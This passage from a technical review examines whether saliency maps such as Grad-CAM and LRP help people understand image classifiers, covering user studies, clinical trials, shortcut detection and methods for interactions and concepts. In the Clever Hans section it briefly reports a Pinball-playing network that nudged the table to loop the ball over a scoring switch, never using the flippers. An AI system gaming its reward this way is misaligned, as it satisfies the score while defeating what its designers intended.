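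The maps look more useful when the results are weighted to match the ordinary mix of ImageNet photographs, without the adversarial ones. With this weighting, people judged 84.8% of labels correctly without an aid and up to 88.8% with a heatmap. But the map of the most prominent object, which contained no information about the classifier, also gave a gain in this range. The gain is therefore not good evidence that people learned anything about how the network reached its answer.

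*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 people each, covering Grad-CAM and three networks designed to be interpretable. In one study, people saw a bird, the network's answer and a Grad-CAM map, and judged whether the answer was correct. They accepted 72.4% of the correct answers and 67.2% of the wrong ones. The researchers attribute the acceptance of wrong answers to confirmation bias, but nobody judged the answers without a map, so the study doesn't measure how much the maps contributed. The researchers left out this control because they had hidden the species names, and people without a map would have had nothing to judge by.

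Another of their tasks measures separately how well people predict the network's choice and how well they catch its errors. People saw four Grad-CAM maps of the same bird, each made for a different species. When the network was wrong, 53.6% of their answers correctly identified the species it had chosen, but only 26.4% identified the correct species, about the 25% expected from guessing. The maps evidently contained some information about which species the network preferred and almost none about which was right. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague concepts on fine scales and for hiding values that some of the interpretable networks use. These objections mainly concern the networks that compare images with stored examples, and don't undermine this four-way choice.

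### Trials with clinicians

Most people can't identify a bird species, but a clinician may recognise a wrong diagnosis and understand why a highlighted area is suspicious. If maps help anyone catch errors, they should help clinicians.

Wiens, Sjoding and their co-authors (2023) note that regulators had called for explanations as a protection against AI errors before anyone had established that they worked. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), including Wiens and Sjoding, tested this idea in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, a randomised trial with hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital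 doctors, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with image-based explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone.

According to a summary by the British charity Patient Safety Learning (2023), accuracy was 4.4 percentage points above the baseline when participants saw an ordinary model's predictions and explanations. It was 11.3 points below the baseline when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, and adding explanations did not prevent this drop. The 4.4-point gain doesn't show that the explanations helped, because the baseline also lacked AI predictions.

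The University of Michigan, where Wiens and Sjoding work, reported in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. These highlights pointed to the model's actual fault, but to benefit from them a clinician would have had to work out that a highlighted area of bone meant the model was responding to the patient's age instead of a disease.

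*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, most of them saliency maps. Of the 34 studies that explicitly measured the effect on decisions, it classed 23 as positive, 6 as mixed, 4 as showing no effect and 1 as negative. This count overstates the case for maps, because some of the benefit came from the AI's predictions. In one study classed as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans under three conditions, always in the same order. They were 82.5% accurate unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, even though the map came last and any benefit from practice would have favoured it.

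The studies in the review are also mostly small, with a median of 10 clinicians. Ud Din and colleagues rate only 8 as having a low risk of bias. Two of those 8 gave discouraging results. In one, 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM maps while treating patients, and did not change their diagnoses. In the other, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer using increasingly detailed explanations. The extra detail made the explanations harder to understand and the diagnoses less accurate, but did not affect trust.

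The review also found evidence of over-reliance, where people accept an AI's answer without checking it enough. In one study, clinicians accepted the AI's answer in 86% of the cases where it had deliberately been made wrong. In two others, explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations reduce over-reliance. The two with good results used explanations designed for that purpose, for example by presenting competing arguments. Saliency maps such as Grad-CAM's, by contrast, present only the evidence for the network's answer.

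The best favourable result comes from *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), in which 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions using AI predictions, with and without explanations. Their average accuracy was 82.7% with explanations and 79.9% without (p = 0.013). This difference measures what the explanations added to the predictions, unlike the 4.4-point figure in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues. The effect was small (0.29 standard deviations) and uneven, as 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The system's explanations were meant to resemble a dermatologist's own, so the result may not apply to a plain heatmap.

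*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports a larger but much less convincing gain. Three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at each image twice. A fairer test would give half the readers the maps first, or compare the second reading with a second reading without maps.

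Testing clinicians online may reveal little about how experts would use the same aid at a hospital workstation. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), radiographers and students viewed X-rays on their own devices, one image at a time. Accuracy was lower than expected, and the radiographers did not do significantly better than the students.

### Trust and preference

Many studies ask people what they think of the pictures but don't measure how well they do a task with them. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* (2026) reports that trust rose in 86.7% of expert evaluations after the experts saw Grad-CAM maps. But more trust is an improvement only if the network is trustworthy, and the paper treats the maps as evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.

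Other clinicians have been much less impressed. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists judged five maps of muscle disease. Most said the maps had limited diagnostic value, and some distrusted the highlighted regions or the colour scale. In *Co-Annotator* (2026), trainee doctors examining eye scans accepted heatmaps most readily as suggestions. They wanted two or three marked points, each with a reason, such as possible fluid in the retina.

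People can also misjudge their own understanding. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often misjudged how well they understood six kinds of AI output. The participants in *HIVE* rated their understanding lower after learning their scores. Even so, they would choose a network without explanations over one with them only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. People may therefore give up accuracy for explanations that don't help them catch errors.

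### What distinguishes the tasks

Maps helped most when the location of the evidence was enough to reveal the network's rule. A map that highlights the snow beside a wolf, but not the wolf, shows that the network is using the background. A map that highlights a fox's ear is less informative, because both species being compared have ears and the map doesn't show which detail of the ear matters. Colin and colleagues measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that maps were less useful when the regions were more alike. They had only three sets of images, which also differed in other ways, so similarity is a plausible but unproven explanation.

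How much a map can help also depends on the task. In the husky experiment, participants had to work out an unfamiliar rule, and without maps they had few clues. The neurosurgeons already had their own expertise and the AI's prediction, and the map showed them only where the evidence for that prediction was supposed to lie. Catching an error also requires knowing the right answer, which a map of the network's evidence doesn't provide.

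Automatic scores are poor predictors of which maps will help people. Colin and colleagues found that deletion scores had at most a weak relationship with usefulness, and possibly a negative one. Deletion scores are an unreliable measure of faithfulness, so this doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant. Nguyen and colleagues tested scores that measure how well a map locates the object. The highest correlation with people's accuracy was 0.22, and people often judged a label correctly even when the map missed the object.

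## What happened when the pictures were used in practice

In the experiments with clinicians and online volunteers, participants could only look at the pictures. Engineers who build a network can also edit the image, search the training data or retrain the network. The best-known successes of saliency maps came from researchers who did these things after a map made them suspicious.

### A source tag on photographs of horses

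Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from people around him. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in two image classifiers, a CNN and a Fisher vector classifier. A Fisher vector classifier is an older kind of program that summarises statistics of small image patches and isn't a neural network. Both classifiers did very well on the test photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007, a public dataset of 9,963 images.

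Researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to make maps of horse photographs for two classifiers, a CNN and a Fisher vector classifier. The CNN's maps marked the horse and rider, but on some photographs the Fisher vector classifier's maps mainly marked the lower left corner, which contained a tag giving the photograph's source. The researchers then checked the dataset and found such tags on about a fifth of the horse photographs. The tags were distinctive of that class, and nobody had noticed the problem before.

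The researchers edited the photographs to check whether the tag affected the answer. Cutting the tag out made the Fisher vector classifier much less sure of "horse" but hardly changed the CNN's output. Pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". They had found the tag using the map, and these edits showed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on it.

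The CNN also had a shortcut, which the researchers missed when they looked through maps for all 20 classes. They found it with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which shrinks the maps to a common size and groups similar ones. SpRAy estimates the number of groups by calculating a list of numbers called eigenvalues from the similarities between maps and finding a jump in the list. For example, if the list began 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.6, the jump after the fourth value would suggest four groups. A person then looks at a few maps from each group.

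The groups for aeroplanes were unusually distinct. In one group, the maps highlighted the borders of the image, where software had added padding to make the photograph square. The padding on aeroplane photographs was mostly plain blue, and the CNN had learned to use it. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed this by changing the padding, which strongly affected the output. The pattern was easier to find across many maps than in a single map, because blue at the edge of an aeroplane photograph looks like sky.

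The researchers also made maps for a neural network that played the video game Pinball. After long training, its maps highlighted a few high-scoring switches but not the flippers. The researchers watched the games these maps came from and saw that the network never used the flippers. It nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a switch indefinitely. The maps alone wouldn't have revealed this, since a network might ignore the flippers for many reasons.

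According to *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (2026), researchers have since combined SpRAy with Class Artifact Compensation, a method for reducing a trained model's reliance on such a cue.

### Known biases in tumour slides

Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2019), in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, made LRP maps for CNNs that look for cancer in microscope images of tissue. They report that the maps revealed three kinds of bias in the data, and that changing the training removed the effects. However, they had planted the biases or knew about them beforehand:

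- **A mark on one class.** The researchers put a square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top left corner of every cancer image, covering one pixel in 1,600. The network classified every test image correctly, and its maps marked the square.
- **Labels based on the central cell.** In a set of 2,116 breast tissue images, each label described only the cell in the middle. The maps of a network trained on these images concentrated on the centre. When the researchers trained another network on randomly placed crops, its maps spread more evenly.
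- **A missing type of tissue.** They trained a skin cancer network without examples of necrosis, or dead tissue. Its maps then treated large areas of necrosis as evidence of cancer, while those of a network trained with necrosis did not.

The results show that someone who knows what to look for can see a strong bias in an LRP map. Hägele and colleagues go further and say that a single affected image can be enough to detect some biases. That may be true of a bright square in an empty corner, but a map of one image could focus on the centre because the tumour was there. Adebayo and colleagues found that maps from normal networks often highlighted a planted tag, so a highlighted feature doesn't prove that the network relies on it.

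Another reason for some caution is that the researchers used only positive contributions in the convolutional layers when making the maps. This is the z⁺-rule, which Sixt and colleagues criticised for making maps of different classes look alike. The maps may therefore be better evidence of where the network responded than of which class the response supported. For necrosis, the network's output on purely necrotic images would be a more direct check.

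Random crops improved the AUC by 5% on seven fully annotated images. This AUC appears to measure how well the maps distinguished cancer cells from other structures, as it does elsewhere in the study, so the improvement isn't direct evidence of better diagnoses.

The researchers also found a problem they had not planted. A pathologist had labelled 3,961 individual cells in five skin tissue images, and in two of them, the map gave small positive values to immune cells that had moved into the tumour. Without those two images, the map's AUC for finding cancer cells rose to 0.94. The researchers point out that immune cells and tumours often occur together, so a network may learn to associate them. They noticed the problem by comparing the maps with the pathologist's labels, and few hospitals would have thousands of such labels for their own slides.

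### Maps compared with radiologists' outlines

A 2022 study led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta tested how well seven saliency methods locate disease on X-rays, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. The study covered ten findings, such as lung lesions and fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide the reference, and three others outlined the findings independently so the researchers could see how closely the two groups agreed.

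They used two measures, intersection over union (IoU) and hit rate. IoU is the area that two outlines share, divided by the total area they cover. The hit rate is the proportion of X-rays on which the brightest point of the map falls inside the reference outline. If a lesion measures 32 by 32 pixels and the map highlights a 64 by 64 square around it, the IoU is 1,024/4,096, or 0.25. The same map counts as a hit if its brightest point is on the lesion.

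Grad-CAM on a 121-layer CNN with CheXNet's design generally did best. Averaged over the ten findings, its IoU was 24.0% lower than the second group of radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. For lung lesions, which are often small, its IoU was 76.2% lower. It did worse on small or irregular shapes, as expected for a map enlarged from a coarse grid. Its IoU was higher than the radiologists' for consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material) and atelectasis (partly collapsed lung), but its hit rate was not significantly higher.

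These maps came from an ensemble of 30 CNNs. When the researchers instead used the best single network for each finding, the IoU was lower for all ten findings. A hospital that runs one network may therefore get less accurate maps than the ensemble produced.

A low localisation score doesn't show whether the map or the network is at fault. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the ensemble had an AUC of 0.969, yet the brightest point of the map fell on the device in only 35.5% of cases. Perhaps the network used the device and Grad-CAM put the bright area in the wrong place. Or the map may have been right, and the network relied on something else that is common in patients with devices, such as the look of a portable X-ray taken in bed. To find out, an engineer could replace the device in the image with realistic tissue and run the network again. If the network's score for support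 devices fell sharply, the map had missed something important. If it stayed the same, the network didn't need the device for its answer and might have relied on another cue.

The outline may also be the wrong reference. A radiologist marks the whole tube, while a network may need only its tip to recognise it. A faithful map would then have a low IoU even though the network had worked correctly.

*MedicalPatchNet* (2026) presents a network designed to avoid part of this uncertainty. The network assesses patches of the X-ray and builds its map from those assessments, without a separate saliency method, so a misplaced highlight is more likely to reflect what the network responded to. Its average AUC over the same ten findings was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for a standard CNN.

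In 2021, Arun, Gaw and colleagues published a broader test, *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They compared eight saliency methods with networks trained specifically to locate disease. The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if a map marks most of the diseased pixels and few others:

| Task | Saliency methods | Network trained to locate the disease |
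|---|---|---|
| Outlining a collapsed lung | 0.024 to 0.224 | 0.404 |
| Finding pneumonia | 0.160 to 0.519 | 0.596 |

The networks trained to locate disease had an advantage because they had learned from examples with the disease marked, while an ordinary classifier learns only whether it is present. The comparison still suggests that a doctor who wants to know where the disease is would do better with a network built for that purpose.

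Arun and colleagues also tested repeatability, by comparing maps from two separately trained networks of the same design, and reproducibility, by comparing maps from networks of different designs. Most saliency methods did worse on both tests than the networks trained to locate disease. Low repeatability is a practical problem for a hospital that updates its software, because the highlighted area may move when the diagnosis doesn't. It doesn't prove that either map is wrong, because two classifiers can reach the same answer from different parts of an X-ray, and faithful maps would then differ.

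### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, researchers published many networks for detecting COVID-19 on chest images. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods in Combating Pandemics* (2021), Giuste, Shi and colleagues reviewed 151 papers and noted that few AI systems had made a real difference to patients. They blamed this largely on a lack of transparency and argued that explanations would help doctors trust the systems.

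*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, from the same year, suggests a more basic problem. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined CNNs trained on public X-rays. Many such datasets took the COVID-19 images from one source and the negative images from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the diagnosis. The saliency maps highlighted parts of the lungs, but often also side markers, arrows and the edges of the image. The style of the side markers differed between the sources.

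The maps gave reason to suspect a shortcut, but other tests provided stronger evidence. The researchers tested the networks on X-rays from hospital systems that had not supplied the training data, and performance fell sharply. They also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. The altered images showed differences between the sources, such as the style of a marker, that a map can't display. When the researchers edited some of the suspected features directly, the networks' outputs changed.

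A drop in performance at a new hospital could have other causes, such as different patients or equipment, so the external tests alone wouldn't have shown that the markers were a problem. The edits linked particular features to the output, and the external tests showed that the networks' success depended heavily on where the images came from. A doctor looking at a single map with a bright area in the lungs could have missed this.

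### Grad-CAM with checks, in 2026

Some application papers now test their heatmaps as well as showing a few selected examples. In *AgroVisNet* (2026), Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah trained a small CNN to recognise diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd from photographs taken in Bangladesh. It classified 99.52% of 1,870 test images correctly. The researchers conclude from Grad-CAM maps that the network relies on diseased parts of the leaf rather than the background.

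They also ran deletion and insertion tests on 200 images, comparing Grad-CAM and a variant, Grad-CAM++, with a random order:

| Test | Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ | Random order | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.932 and 0.925 | 0.902 | Higher |
| Deletion | 0.356 and 0.340 | 0.225 | Lower |

The maps beat a random order on insertion by at most 0.03. They lost on deletion by a wider margin, meaning that removing random pixels reduced the network's confidence faster than removing the highlighted ones. Mandal and colleagues explain that the leaf fills most of the photograph and has useful texture all over, so plenty remains after the highlighted area is removed. This is plausible, but it also means that the network doesn't need the highlighted area, which weakens the claim that its predictions depend on it.

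They prefer insertion and a third measure, the average drop in confidence when the map is used to dim the less important parts of the image. The drop was 41.5% for Grad-CAM and 61.6% for Grad-CAM++, which they take as evidence that Grad-CAM is more faithful. But Grad-CAM's maps were broader, and a map that was bright almost everywhere would cause hardly any drop, because it would leave the photograph nearly unchanged, while explaining nothing. A fair comparison would keep the same amount of the image for both methods.

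As a sanity check, the researchers randomised the final classifier and the last of the network's four stages, and the maps became almost uniform. This shows that the maps depend on what those layers learned, but a map that highlights a spurious cue could also become almost uniform under this test.

The photographs limit what the maps can show. Every leaf filled most of the frame against a uniform background, so there was little else to highlight, and nobody had outlined the diseased areas to compare with the highlights. The maps also highlighted the leaf in all five misclassified images the researchers examined. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 89% across the nine errors in the test set.

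Together, the checks support the modest conclusion that Grad-CAM's maps depend on the trained network and that restoring the highlighted pixels first helps the network slightly more than restoring random ones. The researchers could test the claim about disease by replacing a diseased patch with healthy leaf and seeing whether the answer changes. They could test the claim about backgrounds by putting the same leaves on soil or among other plants. Mandal and colleagues say that a test on field photographs is still needed. The high accuracy they report on two other datasets doesn't replace this test, because they retrained the network on each one. Their tests of altered photographs are more informative about use on a farm, since even the mildest increase in brightness reduced accuracy to 90.21%.

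Other researchers have also trusted the look of a map over an unfavourable test. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (2024) reports a test on chest X-rays that keeps progressively more of the image, in the order given by the map, and records the network's output. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, below the 0.683 for a random mask, while a variant of Integrated Gradients scored 0.735. The paper had judged Grad-CAM's maps to be more focused and easier to interpret, and it advises caution about the test. Such tests do have faults, but the low score may also mean that the maps look plausible without reflecting how the network reached its output. Choosing the test and its pass mark before seeing the results would make it harder to explain away a failure.

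### Guidance on using heatmaps

Lago and colleagues' framework from the US Food and Drug Administration covers fidelity and usefulness as well as plausibility, so a developer who followed it could not rely on a few well-placed heatmaps. However, it is a research framework, and devices are not required to meet it.

Giuste and colleagues refer developers to SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, guidelines for planning and reporting clinical trials of AI systems. They also propose that a medical system should perform well on real data not used in training, earn its users' trust and change their behaviour in ways consistent with medical evidence. Trust is a risky goal by itself, because a neat heatmap could increase a doctor's trust in a COVID-19 network that relies on the letters at the edge of the X-ray.

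*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* gives the most specific advice on heatmaps, recommending quantitative tests before anyone interprets the maps clinically. It also warns that the result of a test can depend on the replacement pixels, the size of the removed patches and the class whose confidence is recorded. For example, if a network wrongly calls a benign lesion malignant, covering the lesion may reduce its confidence in "malignant" and raise its confidence in "benign". A map that highlights the lesion would then pass a deletion test that recorded confidence in "malignant" but fail one that recorded confidence in "benign".

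## Context inside the image and inside the network

The source tags, side markers and padding that researchers found with heatmaps each sat in one part of the image. But many labels depend on how things in an image relate to one another. For example, a heart counts as enlarged when it is wide relative to the chest. In a position paper, Tomaszewska and Biecek argue that popular explanation methods fail in such cases.

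### Kinds of context in an image

They divide context within an image into semantic, spatial and scale context, extending an older scheme from computer vision:

| Kind | Relation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Objects that appear together | A blackboard suggests that a bare room with a chair is a classroom |
| Semantic | Parts of one object | Shoes with wheels attached are rollerblades |
| Spatial | Distance | A person wearing a stethoscope is probably a doctor, and one touched by its end is a patient |
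| Spatial | Inside or outside | Flowers may be in a vase or beside it |
| Spatial | Order | A train whose carriages are nearer the tunnel than its engine is leaving the tunnel |
| Spatial | Orientation | A man holding roses may face a woman or have his back to her |
| Spatial | Neighbourhood | A pathologist also looks at the tissue around a lesion |
| Scale | Size against a known object | A silver hoop may be a ring or a bracelet |

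A heatmap can show some of the context inside an image. If it marks the blackboard, the reader learns what suggested a classroom. But the right map depends on which classes are being compared. Tomaszewska and Biecek point out that a network needs only the wheels to tell rollerblades from shoes, but might use both shoes and wheels to tell rollerblades from cats. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025), Elisha, Cohen and colleagues likewise separate "why husky?" from "why husky and not shih-tzu?", and criticise existing tests for mostly covering the first. Software could fix this part of the problem by printing the question beside the map.

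Arrangement is harder to show in a saliency map. The example of two triangles whose angle decides the class is only an illustration, so Tomaszewska and Biecek also looked for failures in trained networks. They fine-tuned ResNet50 and a vision transformer to estimate either the distance to the nearest vehicle in road photographs or the orientation of a simple shape. They then explained correct predictions with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, occlusion and LIME. In a photograph where the nearest vehicle was 8 to 20 metres away, LIME highlighted the vehicle, but the same map would also suit a network that tells cars from planes.

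Tomaszewska and Biecek call these maps inaccurate as well as vague, but they judged a few examples by eye and didn't measure faithfulness. A network that estimates distance probably does use the vehicle's pixels, so LIME's map may have been correct. But it doesn't show whether the network relied on the vehicle's apparent size, its height in the picture or something else.

They propose moving from explaining "where" to explaining "how", meaning how objects are arranged. They call for datasets with controlled arrangements, a benchmark, measures of how much a network uses spatial context, and explanations that add rules or other information to heatmaps.

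### Covering the surroundings

In *Does context matter in digital pathology?*, Tomaszewska, Sperkowski and Biecek (2023) tested whether networks use the area around the region being classified. Their microscope images measured 96 by 96 pixels, but the label, tumour or normal, depended only on the central 32 by 32 square. They tested two CNNs and four transformers trained on the full images, covering the surrounding area with a black border that grew inwards until only the centre was left.

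DenseNet121, a CNN of the same design as CheXNet, found 80% of the tumours with the full image and about 40% with only the centre visible. One of the transformers fell from 84% to almost none because it classified nearly every centre-only image as normal. As the border grew, DenseNet121's classification changed at least once for 48% of the images, and for some it switched back and forth.

Tomaszewska and colleagues conclude that context is valuable for the network's predictions. As in other deletion tests, though, part of the decline may come from the unfamiliar black border, which at its widest fills eight ninths of the image. It would be fairer to replace the surroundings with tissue from other slides, or to train a second network on the centres alone. The results show that the networks' answers depend on what lies outside the labelled square, but not what relation between the centre and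 its surroundings the networks had learned, if any.

### Why one value per pixel cannot express a relation

Suppose x₁ and x₂ stand for two marks in an image, each present (1) or absent (0), and the class score is

S = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

A network might score an image 1 if exactly one of two marks, x₁ and x₂, is present and 0 if both or neither are. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) uses a network that behaves like this to show what ordinary attributions miss. The derivative of the score with respect to x₁ is 1 − 2x₂. Along the straight line from a baseline of (0, 0) to an image with both marks, it falls from 1 to −1 and averages 0, so Integrated Gradients gives both marks an attribution of 0. An image with neither mark gets the same attributions.

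Another complete method wouldn't help, because the two attributions would still have to add up to the change in score, which is 0. The marks are interchangeable, so any complete method that treats them equally must give each of them 0.

The missing fact is that the effect of one mark depends on the other. Adding the first mark raises the score by 1 if the second is absent and lowers it by 1 if the second is present. This is an interaction, and four runs of the network are enough to measure it:

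I = S(1, 1) − S(1, 0) − S(0, 1) + S(0, 0)

For the two marks, I is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. If the score were a sum of separate functions of x₁ and x₂, I would be 0. When the score is the larger of two inputs that are both 1, I is −1, because either input is enough. When the score is the smaller of the two, I is +1, because both are needed. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels but about 1.26 billion pairs, so a map with one value per pixel can't show all the pairwise interactions, let alone those among three or more pixels.

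An interaction differs slightly from what Tomaszewska and Biecek are asking for. A network can compare two widths without any interaction between them. Suppose it scores an enlarged heart as the width of the heart minus half the width of the chest. One more pixel of heart width always adds 1 to the score, whatever the width of the chest, so the widths don't interact. Conversely, a large I shows that two patches matter jointly, but it doesn't show whether the network uses their distance, angle or order. To find that out, someone has to move the objects in the image.

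### Attributions for pairs and groups

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee's method, Integrated Hessians, applies Integrated Gradients twice. The attribution of feature i is itself a function of the image, so the method can divide it among the features again. For two different features, the result is

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′)(xⱼ − xⱼ′) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²S/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

with the second derivative taken at x′ + αβ(x − x′). In the example with two marks, the second derivative is −2 everywhere and αβ averages 1/4, so the pair gets −0.5 in each order. Each mark gets 0.5 for its own effect, and the four values add up to 0, as they should. An image with neither mark gets 0 throughout, so the method can tell the two images apart. The size of a pair's value still depends on the definition, since the total for the pair is −1 by this method and −2 by the four-run formula.

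ReLU networks consist of linear pieces, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, and the method would find no interactions. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with a smooth curve called SoftPlus. This needs no retraining, but the method then explains a slightly different network. In simulations with known interactions among ten features, it found the important pairs faster than most alternatives. They measured its speed with up to 500 features, far fewer than the pixels in a photograph. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) develops the same idea of repeated attribution into a general theory, so far only for Integrated Gradients.

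*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis of pixel interactions to full-sized images. A segmentation program first divides the photograph into regions. Within a region, H-Sets forms a group by starting from the pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients attribution and adding pixels that interact strongly with it, up to 2,000 for an ImageNet photograph. It builds five groups, gives each a value, and combines them in one saliency map.

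The H-Sets maps did well on ROAD, the deletion test that fills removed pixels from their neighbours. On VGG-16 with ImageNet photographs, H-Sets scored 0.34 and Integrated Gradients 0.13, where higher is better. On bird photographs the scores were closer, at 0.65 and 0.61. H-Sets uses interactions to make a better map of where the important pixels are, but it does little to show relations between objects. It favours pixels from the same region, whereas a distance or an angle relates separate regions, and the final map again has one value per pixel. The published rule also keeps only pairs whose second derivative is above 0.5, so it would discard the two marks in the example, whose second derivative is −2.

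### From "where" to "what"

The call for "how" is partly a response to Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), who argued in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* that explanations should show what a network detects as well as where. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) changes one step of layer-wise relevance propagation. At a chosen layer, it keeps the relevance of selected channels and sets the rest to zero before continuing down to the pixels. If a "fur" channel has a relevance of 4 and an "eye" channel has 2, CRP passes down only the 4 to produce the map for fur. The maps for all the channels in the layer add up to the ordinary map.

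Achtibat and colleagues show what a channel detects by displaying real images in which it was most relevant to the output, rather than those that activated it most. In one example, the ordinary map for a northern flicker, a type of woodpecker, mainly marks its head. CRP divides the relevance among channels that seem to detect red spots, black eyes, dots and stripes, and the dotted plumage contributes most. The researchers named the channels by looking at the example images, and say their choice of names was subjective.

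The researchers also tested one interpretation of a saliency map by intervening on the network. The map for a photograph of a safe highlighted a band across the middle, which contained a faint watermark. The channels involved seemed to detect written characters. Switching off the 20 most relevant channels in turn showed that the watermark contributed to the prediction but didn't determine it. One of these channels also responded to watermarks on whistles, mops and can openers, and to a puma's whiskers and spiders' webs, so removing that channel altogether could harm legitimate predictions.

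In a user study, people saw explanations of two networks and judged whether a black border around the image had affected the prediction. Only one network had learned to use the border. Guessing would give 50% in each column:

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

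People who saw Integrated Gradients maps did worst and were the most confident. Those who saw CRP gave it the lowest rating for clarity. Achtibat and colleagues had told participants which flaw to look for, so the study doesn't show that CRP would reveal a flaw nobody suspected.

Tomaszewska and Biecek object that naming the highlighted regions wouldn't help with the triangles, because the explanation would list two triangles for both images. That seems too pessimistic, because later filters combine earlier channels by position, so a single channel can respond to an arrangement. Achtibat and colleagues describe one VGG-16 channel as "animal on branch" and trace it to lower channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. If a network puts the two triangle images in different classes, its internal activations must differ between them. CRP might find the channel responsible, but a person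 would still have to recognise from the examples that it responds to an angle.

Several newer methods also combine identifying concepts with locating them in the image. *LLEXICORP* (2025) uses a language model to turn CRP's output into sentences. Its prompt instructs the model to consider a learned association if the concept doesn't appear in the image, which may well produce a plausible but untested explanation. *Show and Tell* (2025) builds a network that computes a map for each named concept before it classifies the image. Users can test the explanation by editing a concept in one place and seeing how the prediction changes. *ConEx* (2026) attaches concepts to saliency maps for existing networks, without retraining or human labels.

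None of these three is designed mainly to express relations. CoReX, a method from *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024), comes closer to what Tomaszewska and Biecek want because it explains a classifier through concepts and the spatial relations between them. For example, a teapot and a vase may both have a handle, a spout and painted flowers. A list of these concepts may not separate them, but a rule about the spout's position relative to the handle could.

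### Several regions that are each enough

A single map also hides alternative explanations. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided ImageNet photographs into 49 patches each and searched for small sets of patches that preserved at least 90% of a VGG network's original confidence with everything else blacked out. Ten patches or fewer were enough for about 80% of the photographs. When the researchers chose the patches by Grad-CAM's ranking instead, ten were enough for only about half.

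The reported average of about two separate sufficient regions per photograph doesn't fit the paper's own breakdown. In the widest search, 79% of photographs had one region, 15% had two and about 3% had more, which gives an average of about 1.2. Some photographs evidently have several regions that are each sufficient, but on these figures most have only one.

Their structured attention graphs display the sufficient sets and show how removing patches one by one lowers the network's confidence. In the three-patch X-ray from the earlier comparison of deletion and insertion, patches B and C together gave a probability of 0.9, the same as the whole image. The graph would start from B and C at 0.9 and branch to B alone and C alone, both at 0.1, so a reader could see that the network needs both. Patch A would not appear because its probability of 0.6 is below the threshold.

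Shitole and colleagues gave 60 students ten pairs of partly covered photographs and asked which of each pair the network would classify with more confidence. Students with a graph got 8.6 right on average, compared with 5.3 for Grad-CAM and 5.4 for another saliency method. Guessing would give 5. The comparison favours the graphs because they already contain the network's confidence for many partly covered versions of the photograph. They are useful for the same reason, since readers can see the network's results instead of inferring them from a map, though the graphs took longer to read. The graphs show which patches the network needs together and which can replace each other, but they don't show whether the arrangement matters, because the patches never move.

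### Maps as hypotheses

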